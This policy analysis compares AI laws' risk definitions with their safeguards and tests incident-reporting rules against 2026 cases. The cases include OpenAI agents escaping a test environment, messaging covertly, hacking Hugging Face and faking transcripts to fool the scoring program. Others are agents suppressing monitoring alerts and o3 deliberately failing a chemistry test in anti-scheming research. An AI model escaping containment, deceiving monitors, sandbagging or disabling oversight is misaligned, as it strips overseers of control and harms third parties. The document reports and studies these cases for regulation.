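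Human review follows the same split, but less consistently. It requires a decision that somebody can reverse, so it cannot address harms such as a mass poisoning. Hiring decisions can be reversed, yet New York City does not require human review of them. The EU is marked "partly" because the people supervising a hiring system must be able to override it, but Article 14 does not give rejected applicants a right to have the decision reviewed.

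All six of the catastrophe and capability rows include a requirement to report incidents, but so do two of the four rows about decisions. The kind of risk has more influence on what triggers a report than on whether one is required. Colorado's 2024 law required a report after unlawful discrimination, which could affect just one person, while SB 53 mostly requires one only after death or injury.

Evaluators can also use a law's definition of risk to decide what to test for, even where the definition doesn't determine whether the law requires a test. A New York City auditor compares selection rates by race and sex, while an evaluator working under SB 1047 would have tried to get help with a weapon from the model.

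The kind of risk a law addresses barely predicts whether it requires audits. One of the four laws about decisions has a full audit requirement (25 percent), compared with two of the other six (33 percent). If the EU's outside checks on some biometric systems also count, the first figure rises to 50 percent and the order reverses, so the difference is too fragile to mean much. Cooley (2026) also points to third-party audits in the EU's Digital Services Act and South Carolina's Age-Appropriate Code Design, which regulate online content.

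Whether a law requires public disclosure seems to depend more on the continent than on the risk category. All five American catastrophe rows include a disclosure requirement. So did Colorado's 2024 law, which would have made companies post a statement about how they managed the risk of discrimination. The EU's systemic-risk rules cover many of the same weapons and cyberattacks as SB 53, but Article 55 does not require providers to publish their assessments. One possible reason is that the EU has an AI Office to read such documents, while California relies more on journalists and watchdog groups.

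### Holding the definition constant

California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 are the best pair for testing whether the definition of catastrophic risk determines the audit requirement, because they define that risk in the same way and cover the same developers. Only Illinois requires an audit, so the definition does not determine the requirement. DLA Piper (2026) finds the scope and substance of all three state frontier laws very similar, "with the prominent exception" of the Illinois audit. California's bill also had an audit requirement until legislators removed it in September 2025.

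Colorado's 2024 law and New York City's Local Law 144 are a rougher match. Both address discrimination by automated tools, but only the city's law requires an independent audit. It covers just hiring and promotion, where an auditor can count who was selected. Colorado's law also covered health care and legal services. If a hospital's software decides how soon each patient sees a doctor, there is no obvious equivalent of being selected, and a fair comparison would have to account for how ill the patients are. The city law's narrower scope may therefore explain part of the difference, but not all of it, because Colorado could have required audits for hiring tools and let hospitals assess themselves.

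So the kind of risk predicts notice quite well, human review fairly well and audits hardly at all. Something else must explain the audits.

### Lobbying, copying and existing practice

Lobbying is the most obvious possible explanation for why the required safeguards differ. California's legislative staff attributed the 2025 amendments to opponents' concerns. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes "heavy industry influence" on the negotiations that removed the audit requirement from New York's bill. It dates the removal to after the bill passed, but the requirement seems to have been dropped before the vote. Illinois kept its audit requirement despite a fierce tech lobby, though that lobby did not include Anthropic and OpenAI.

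Three states are too few to show that the two companies' absence decided the outcome. They may have stayed out because they expected to lose, and a bill that passed the House 110 to 0 could probably have lost some votes and still passed. Still, lobbying and the threat of a veto fit the pattern of audit requirements much better than the definitions do. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which required an audit, and California legislators removed the audit requirement from the next bill before sending it to him.

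Lobbying can't explain the notice column. Nobody seems to have proposed that frontier developers notify the possible victims of a catastrophe, so lobbyists didn't have to get such a duty removed. It stayed out of the negotiations because of the kind of risk involved.

Copying also makes a bill's definition look more predictive of its safeguards than it is, because legislators who borrow a bill take both together. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) compared the texts of 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between 2023 and April 2025. A model bill from the Lawyers' Committee, which was the basis for the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, shared substantial language with 11 other bills. Another model bill matched seven state bills, but the human resources company Workday reportedly developed and promoted it, so copying is hard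 to distinguish from lobbying in that case.

Copying explains why the three frontier laws have so much in common, but not why Illinois added an audit.

Lawmakers also base requirements on what companies already do. In SB 53's findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frontier AI frameworks as an industry practice. It wanted to make their reporting more consistent. A developer can also meet the transparency report requirement by including the information in a system card, the document that many companies already publish with a new model. Existing practice explains the framework and report requirements better than the definition of catastrophic risk does. It may also help explain why audit requirements were harder to enact, since an annual audit of the whole framework was not yet standard.

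### Regulators, free speech and federal pressure

Some differences in safeguards depend on which authorities already existed. The EU had notified bodies and market surveillance authorities from product-safety law, so it could have them check AI systems. California had an emergency office that could receive incident reports. New York put its AI office in the department that supervises banks. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi finds that institutional capacity and party alignments affect which states adopt AI policies for consumer protection or economic development.

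Government agencies' existing powers explain who receives a report better than they explain what a company must do. A state without staff to examine frontier models might hire outsiders or require developers to hire them. That would explain the Illinois audit requirement, but California and New York had much the same shortage of staff and did not keep their audit requirements.

For the most capable models, American laws require more public statements about risk than the EU does, so free speech limits don't seem to explain the differences in the table. The US Constitution restricts the government's power to make companies speak, which might limit disclosure requirements. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online services assess the risks of exposing children to harmful content, because it probably forced companies to state opinions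 on a contested subject. Yet SB 53, which became law a year later, requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. Free speech may have mattered more in Colorado, where it was part of xAI's case against the 2024 law.

Federal pressure is harder to judge because it takes several forms. Congress can *preempt* state laws by overriding them with a federal statute. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, but the administration can sue a state or threaten its funding. The Policy Circle's *What Congress Is Doing on AI and Why It Matters* describes one bill, H.R. 5388, that would set national rules and limit the growth of state ones. The Center Square reported that the White House proposed a blueprint for federal legislation in March 2026, but that no federal framework had left committee in either chamber.

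Colorado's timing best fits the idea that federal pressure weakened safeguards. The Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit in April 2026, and the state replaced its law in May. But the governor's working group had already settled on lighter duties. California weakened SB 53 in September 2025, three months before Trump's order against state AI laws, although Congress had debated a moratorium on such laws that summer. Illinois passed the strictest of the three frontier laws, including an audit requirement, after both the order and the Justice Department's move, which suggests that federal pressure does not reliably weaken safeguards.

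Federal pressure may have encouraged the states to copy each other. Critics of state AI laws usually complain that companies can't follow fifty different laws, and Levi and colleagues call the state laws an "emerging patchwork". Identical definitions are a good answer to that complaint. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have essentially created a national framework without federal action.

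If Congress or a federal agency adopts incident-reporting rules, California's emergency office can let developers follow them instead of the state's, provided the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent and aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rules also violates SB 53. Congress could still preempt this arrangement.

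### Definitions chosen to fit the duties

All these explanations assume that lawmakers define a risk and then decide what to do about it. Lawmakers may also agree on the duties first and then look for a definition that fits them. Colorado's 2026 law is the most likely example, because its drafters already wanted disclosure before they had a bill.

Legislators could reduce the number of reports SB 53 requires by narrowing its definition of a critical safety incident, without changing the duty to report. In that case, the definition would follow from a decision about how much reporting companies should have to do.

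*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes a broader version of this strategy called "subsystem shopping", which means placing a new issue in whichever existing policy area offers the best chance of success. Someone who wants to regulate hiring software could present it as a matter of civil rights, consumer protection or labour law, each of which has its own allies and usual remedies. They would then be choosing the definition of the problem, the remedy and the supporters together. Colorado's change of focus from discrimination to notices about automated decisions looks like an example, and the new bill got broad bipartisan support.

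However, their evidence comes from an earlier period. It consists of a survey of 129 state legislative offices, about 2 percent of those invited, and four case studies of laws passed between 2019 and 2022. It makes the strategy plausible but can't show that Colorado's legislators used it in 2026.

The Future of Privacy Forum found that regulating consequential decisions was the most common approach among state legislators. It said the usual goal was to create incentives for fairness, transparency and oversight. If legislators chose this category because they already wanted notices and human review, it is less impressive that the category predicts those safeguards.

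In the EU's rules for general-purpose models, the category based on capability seems to have come first and led to the duty to measure capability, which is the more usual order. In other rows of the table, the safeguard can lead to the category instead.

### What AGORA can show

A larger sample might help, and AGORA is an obvious source. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) explains that one annotator reads each document and decides which of 77 codes apply, then a second annotator reviews the work. The codes include risks such as bias, harms such as death or injury, and governance strategies such as evaluation or disclosure.

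In principle, anyone could use the dataset to check whether documents about bias require evaluations more often than all other documents do. Arnold and colleagues list a very similar question for future research, namely how far policy problems are "coupled with relevant policy solutions".

Three features of the data would make the answer hard to interpret. When AGORA was launched, its codes applied to whole documents, so a risk tag and a strategy tag could come from unrelated passages. AGORA's entry for SB 53 lists 16 governance strategies, which a second editor has not yet checked. The statute also provides for initial work on CalCompute, a public computing project, and any tag that came from those provisions would still count as a strategy in a law about catastrophic risk.

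Some of the relationship between risk category and safeguard also comes from overlap in the codebook. Arnold and colleagues illustrate the code for bias by quoting a rule that forbids employers to use a hiring tool without a recent bias audit, and "audit" is also a keyword for the evaluation code. A law like New York City's could therefore get both tags from a single sentence.

Another problem is that 140 of the 168 fully annotated documents in the dataset in July 2024 were federal laws or regulations, or parts of them. Agreement between annotators was good on average, at 0.83 where 1 is perfect, but it fell to 0.43 for some codes, and the average comes from a test on just 21 documents.

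Narayanan and Rathinam (2025), in *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, used the database to study 147 AI-related enactments by Congress from January 2020 to March 2025, most of them parts of annual defence bills. Their analysis for the Emerging Technology Observatory counts risks, harms and strategies but does not relate them to each other. Evaluations are among the most common strategies, but the term includes very different kinds of review. One example of an impact assessment is a Coast Guard review of whether unmanned vessels would be useful for its missions, which has little in common with a check for discrimination.

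Two related projects don't settle whether the risk category predicts the safeguard. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury et al., 2026) measures how thoroughly 684 federal documents cover each risk, but not which safeguards they require for it. AISLE, a Brown University portal, assesses bills with 159 questions, which is detailed enough to be useful, but when it launched in March 2026, researchers had evaluated only about 100 of the more than 5,000 bills in its library (Brown University's CNTR, 2026).

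*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) has the most promising method. It adapts AGORA's categories to code individual passages for both risk and governance approach. Coding state laws this way would separate SB 53's safety duties from its computing project, but it would not show whether drafters chose the risk or the safeguard first.

### Ten rows, about five origins

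Without such a study, the table has to carry most of the weight, and it is less evidence than it appears. Suppose somebody assigned a notice requirement at random to four of the ten rows. The chance of picking exactly the four laws about decisions would be 1 in 210:

10! ÷ (4! × 6!) = 210

But the rows are not independent. The five American catastrophe rows share much of their text and history, and the two Colorado laws came from one legislature. Grouped by origin, there are only five cases: the EU's rules on uses, its rules on models, Colorado, New York City and the American frontier laws. Three of them require notice, and the chance of picking those three at random is 1 in 10:

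5! ÷ (3! × 2!) = 10

Even a count of five overstates the number of separate cases, because the EU's two sets of rules belong to the same Act and Colorado's 2024 exemptions closely resembled the EU's. The finding about notice is still believable, mainly because there is a good practical reason for it. With so few separate cases and at least six rival explanations, the table can't show how much each explanation accounts for the audits.

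Two laws that define a risk category the same way but set different audit rules are enough to disprove the claim that the definition alone determines the audit, however many other laws there are.

### Auditors without a statute

A further case comes from outside the legislatures. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

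- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the others and receives their reports

The risks covered by the accord include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, much as in SB 53. Under the accord, companies should also make sure their models do not hack or otherwise access technical systems in unintended ways. The accord has no casualty threshold for this, and Mascellino connects the wording to incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed.

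The original text had no dates. Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* reports that on December 3, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls will "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas".

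The six companies will therefore have auditors a year before Illinois requires any. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The accord's audits may also be more useful, because its auditors are supposed to assess whether the controls work, while an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer has followed its own framework.

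However, the accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

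Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors, which weakens the simple version of the lobbying explanation, in which companies oppose every outside audit. They may object less to an audit whose scope and timing they can influence and which no attorney general can enforce. The recent incidents probably also made it more urgent for them to promise something, and developers who expect to need an auditor for Illinois in 2028 give up little by hiring one early.

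The signatories left open the possibility of turning these measures into law later. Until then, Congress could preempt the audit that Illinois requires of companies while leaving in place a similar one that they can stop at any time.

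## How the 2026 agent incidents fared under each law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The incident is the best test so far of the laws' reporting rules, because outsiders investigated it in some detail and nobody is known to have been hurt.

### What happened

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal company service, and then to reach the internet through it. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of that service in early July did not realise what the agents had been doing. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages,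 and the company resumed its tests.

By July 8 the agents had a new message board. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can break into software, and OpenAI had not applied many of the safeguards its public products have. Agents stuck on their tasks began looking for help elsewhere. They found Hugging Face login credentials on the internet, used them to get in, ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The agents also broke into OpenAI's research network, where the company found them after a security alert on July 19. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

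The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored, so they could trick the scoring program, and less for the answers.

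OpenAI limited what METR could examine. The inquiry covered June 26 to July 13, which left out the first signs in May and the later stages of the break-in at OpenAI. The three investigators spent six days on site and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the quality of its own investigation. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not public, although METR says the report notes every important redaction. Because there were about 1,300 very long records, the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation whose researcher worked on the inquiry, acknowledges that Sol might have given the investigators a misleading picture.

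Another case became public in September. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers with about 20 edits in the previous decade. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* puts the number closer to 18,000 and says the agents used the wiki to message one another for two months, starting in the spring. Mission Local reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into outside organisations' live systems, and The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

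### The Hugging Face break-in under six reporting rules

Only SB 53 and the EU AI Act applied in July. The other four rows are hypothetical.

| Rule | Status in July 2026 | Words that decide the result | Report required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | "Death or bodily injury"; for deception, "materially increased catastrophic risk" | No, according to the state; arguable for deception |
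| New York RAISE Act, as passed | Replaced in March 2026 | "Demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" | Probably |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Starts January 1, 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 1, 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | "Demonstrably increases the risk" | Probably |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force, but without fines until August 2 | "Serious incident", and whether the model was on the market | Doubtful for the research model, arguable for Sol |

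### SB 53 and the missing injury

Loss of control best describes the break-in among SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident. Hundreds of agents spent days doing things that nobody at OpenAI had asked for or knew about. But SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and this one apparently caused neither.

The clause on a catastrophic risk that becomes reality also does not apply, for a similar reason. The law's list of causes includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but the harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. The clause on model weights also requires an injury. The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but the company did not report in its account that they copied or altered any weights.

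That leaves the clause on deceiving the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, the only one that requires no harm.

Press coverage mostly left out this clause. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that it "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local likewise described the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation.

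The text excludes much less than that, because the exception covers only deception of the developer in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym is designed to elicit break-ins to a particular piece of software through a particular weakness. An agent that falsified its own records during that test was not showing the behaviour the test was designed to elicit. The exception also applies only to the deception clause, so if an agent in a test shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the developer could not use the exception to avoid reporting a loss of control.

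OpenAI could argue that the exception applies because a test run with the safeguards off and instructions to hack is bound to produce some trickery. But nearly any difficult test can lead a model to cheat, so that reading would extend the exception to much of what a developer learns about its models before release.

It is less clear whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the sense the law requires. METR found that they put a lot of effort into faking or erasing parts of their transcripts, the records of what they had done, because they wrongly expected the scoring program to search those records for cheating. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents ran one command while appearing to run another. But all the examples METR found were small trials, and it saw no agent use the trick on a larger scale to get something.

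OpenAI might also say that a scoring program is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. The state could reply that staff and monitoring software rely on the same transcripts to find out what an agent did, so a false entry would mislead them too.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed", so it would struggle to deny that the incident revealed a serious danger. But under SB 53, the deception itself must demonstrate the catastrophic risk, and most of the evidence here comes from the hacking. A few trial runs of a faked command add fairly little, so the case for a mandatory report is reasonable but not strong.

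### The August hearing

California's officials decided that no report was due. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR published its findings about faked transcripts 16 days later, so Snow may have reached that view without them. OpenAI may not have known about the faked transcripts for long by the hearing, since METR's team first arrived on July 29. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it.

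A spokesperson for the office later defended the narrow rule to Mission Local, saying that the legislature never meant companies to report "every cybersecurity incident" to the state. That is a good reason to have some threshold, since an office that watches for catastrophes does not need to hear about the theft of an AI company's payroll data. It is a weaker reason to leave out intrusions by a company's own models, because a rule covering only those intrusions would produce far fewer reports than one covering every incident.

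Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Under the current definitions, legislators cannot easily tell whether a year with few or no incident reports means that companies had no serious incidents, had many that injured nobody, or ignored the law.

### New York and Illinois

The amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 borrow California's definitions, so the argument about deception and the result on everything else would have been the same. The main difference is how quickly OpenAI would have had to report. If the deception clause applied, it would have had 72 hours, and New York's reasonable-belief standard would have made it harder to wait for an internal investigation to finish.

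The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have been much easier to apply. Its list of safety incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls. Both happened in July, and neither had to injure anyone to count. An incident also had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Agents that combine previously unknown flaws to take over another company's servers seem to be good evidence of that risk, since they might do the same to a power company.

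### Senator Wiener's claim about SB 1047

Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because the bill had several triggers for reporting. He is probably right, though the bill's wording leaves OpenAI more room to dispute that than he suggests.

Two of the bill's four triggers fit the known facts: a model doing something other than what a user requested, and a critical failure of controls. The trigger for stolen or escaped weights does not fit, and neither does the one for unauthorised use, which required somebody to use the model to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

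Whatever the trigger, the law covered only an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in only revealed a danger that already existed. New York's original wording would have blocked this argument because it required only evidence of an increased risk. California could have answered that a much worse attack was more likely than before while the agents held working credentials for the systems of a company whose files many other developers use.

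SB 1047 also covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but its public summary gives no computing or cost figure for either model, so it is unclear whether the research model passed those thresholds. It is also unclear whether the model used enough computing to be covered by the current state laws.

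A rule like SB 1047's might even have produced a report before the attack. On June 26, about two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face, they obtained administrator access to the internal service they were using as a message board. A developer that recognised this as a critical failure of controls would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general. But OpenAI's leaders had not yet understood what their staff had seen in May, so they may not have recognised the June incident as something to report.

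It is unclear whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its ban on releasing or using dangerous models exempted training and evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing. The safety protocol and annual audit it required were more relevant. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that California could have started setting up mandatory audits if the bill had passed. An auditor might have asked why OpenAI wasn't monitoring these tests with the software it used on many of its training runs. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

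### Europe and the unreleased model

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the break-in probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules, because OpenAI had not released the research model and Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Küsters calls the gap structural because the most demanding tests of a model's capabilities take place before release.

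This argument is persuasive for the research model. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but that wording most naturally refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned none.

The exemption for unreleased models is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. Redwood Research estimates that about 5 percent of the agents ran on Sol. According to OpenAI, Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If Sol was on the EU market by July, the exemption does not cover what those agents did.

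OpenAI would have to report the incident under the EU AI Act only if it was serious. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law, and copying some test data may not qualify. If the agents also took personal data, there would be a stronger argument that the incident qualified, because taking that data could breach data protection law. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, is easier to apply because it counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. It gives companies five days to report them. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on July 20, so if the breach was serious, OpenAI should have reported it to the Commission by July 25.

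TNW reported that Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about the German wiki but would not say when it arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", and the agents were on the wiki months before OpenAI publicly confirmed the episode on September 5. Regnier said that a report must be precise about the measures a company intends to take, and that the Commission was still in close contact with OpenAI.

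It is also unclear which duty OpenAI was fulfilling. TNW notes that the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so neither the Code's five-day deadline for breaches nor its fifteen-day deadline for serious harm obviously applied. If the wiki let any visitor edit its pages, as wikis usually do, the posts were closer to spam than to a break-in. OpenAI may have filed as a precaution, so the filing is weak evidence that the AI Act requires reports of harmless misbehaviour, though it shows that a company will sometimes report such behaviour when the law is unclear.

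### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under state laws that are much older than SB 53 and have no casualty threshold. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the unfair-competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public-nuisance law, which covers conditions that endanger or obstruct a whole community.

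Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company knew the models were dangerous and the test environment was flawed. He wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

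Neither the complaint's caption nor its opening allegations mention SB 53. The state could still use it, because the unfair-competition law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. Bonta says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which could support such a claim because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework. The state would have to show that those policies were in the framework, and the earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that OpenAI would contest what the framework means. The older laws let the state argue about the danger and the misleading statements without first settling those questions.

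According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the state learned the number through an investigation rather than from incident reports. The state says it still lacks the details because OpenAI answered its subpoenas largely with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. A state office could handle 80 reports, so it is harder to defend a narrow reporting rule as a way to keep the number manageable.

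States without frontier laws have also turned to older statutes. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They told it to preserve its records and asked it to stop evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. A long halt would deprive developers of evaluations they use to find out whether a model is dangerous, and both SB 53's frameworks and Article 55 depend on that knowledge.

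### Proposals for reporting near misses

After the wiki episode, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing misalignment incidents, Gizmodo reported. On September 16, it published its own rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with accounts of six incidents.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the company's disclosure procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer. Employees who want an incident disclosed can appeal to senior leadership if they are overruled. Nobody has to prove an injury, and OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when it is unsure how significant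 an incident is.

The slowest track is generally for complex cases involving third parties, so another incident like the Hugging Face one would probably be on it. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but that legal and security obligations can delay the details. SB 1047 would have required a report to the attorney general within 72 hours, however complicated the case.

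The framework covers incidents that SB 53 would probably miss. In one of the six, an unreleased model added instructions to its own working notes, including directions to ignore messages from its developer, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, models in training tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data. Both look like attempts to deceive or evade the developer, and neither seems to have come from a test designed to provoke such behavior. But it would be hard to show that inventing historical data makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

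An incident from October might be harder to decide. According to Boone's account of the lawsuit, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The exception for evaluations would not apply if agents did this during ordinary work, so the dispute would be about whether they had used deception and how much the episode increased the risk of a catastrophe.

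OpenAI can change or abandon its framework at any time. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events, and that expanding them would be more durable than voluntary disclosure. OpenAI's leaders have also called for a stronger SB 53, according to Mission Local, and Governor Newsom's spokesperson said the law was designed to be updated as threats evolve.

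California could start by removing the words "death or bodily injury" from the clause on loss of control. That would largely undo one of the amendments of September 2025, and the Hugging Face break-in would then very likely have been reportable. The definition of loss of control would also matter much more, because a loose one might cover an agent that ignores a single instruction to stop. SB 1047 and New York's original bill counted an incident only if it increased the risk of a critical harm or provided evidence that the risk had increased. That condition would filter out most trivial cases, but the developer would have to judge the risk first.

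Other proposals deal with what happens after an incident is reported. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine serious incidents, including whether particular training runs produced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR's own inquiry in August did not cover those questions. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

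Küsters proposes that the Commission first clarify how companies should report serious incidents in tests before release, either in the Code of Practice, in guidance on Article 55 or through a separate channel. For investigations, Küsters points to aviation, where independent accident investigators examine test flights as well as certified operations. The AI Office might not have the mandate or the staff to investigate.

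## Alignment failures that the definitions miss

When an agent breaks out of a test, there is usually a victim, as in the Hugging Face case, and the victim can raise the alarm. Many other alignment failures have no victim to report them, so it matters more whether a law requires someone to look for them. California's legislature had some of these failures in mind when it passed SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) quotes the legislature's concern about catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", with loss of control as one example. But most of the duties it enacted apply only under conditions that a serious failure may not meet.

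### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave better when they detect a test, and some perform worse on purpose. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model documents indicating that a high score in chemistry would prevent its release. In some runs, o3 deliberately answered questions wrong. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, trained the model to avoid covert behaviour like this, and the rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also recognised tests more often and behaved better when it did, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

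The EU's Code of Practice addresses this problem most directly, by calling for evaluation methods that make it harder for a model to recognise a test, but only signatories have agreed to follow it. Article 55 of the AI Act requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations from everyone it covers, and the Commission could argue that a test most models recognise doesn't meet that standard.

SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws do not require anyone to look for hidden abilities, but they might require a developer that found one to report it. Suppose a model deliberately fails a test of its knowledge of pathogens, and the developer relaxes its protections because of the low score. The model has deceived its developer and got around a control. The exception for evaluations would not apply, because it covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and this one measures knowledge of biology. A concealed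 ability to help with biological weapons would probably also demonstrate the increased catastrophic risk that SB 53's deception clause requires.

New York City's audit of hiring tools has an unexpected advantage in detecting alignment failures because auditors normally use records of real applicants, whom the agent ranked before the audit began. Frontier developers can't use this method to test for weapons risks, since they would have to wait for real attacks.

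### Weakened oversight inside the company

OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts, an example of a model undermining oversight without being released. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a related lapse that Anthropic disclosed, in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. The fault was the company's, but without monitoring it had little chance of noticing a fault in the agents.

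The three state laws are stronger than the EU's on this subject because they explicitly require frameworks and risk summaries to cover internal use. But a developer only has to send the state a summary of "any assessment" it has made, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, so a company that does few assessments can report very little.

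A framework can also address internal deployment without promising much. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI complained that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", a separate document from its main safety policy, contains "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the complaint in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could comply with its framework no matter what its agents do internally, and the attorney general would have no promise to enforce.

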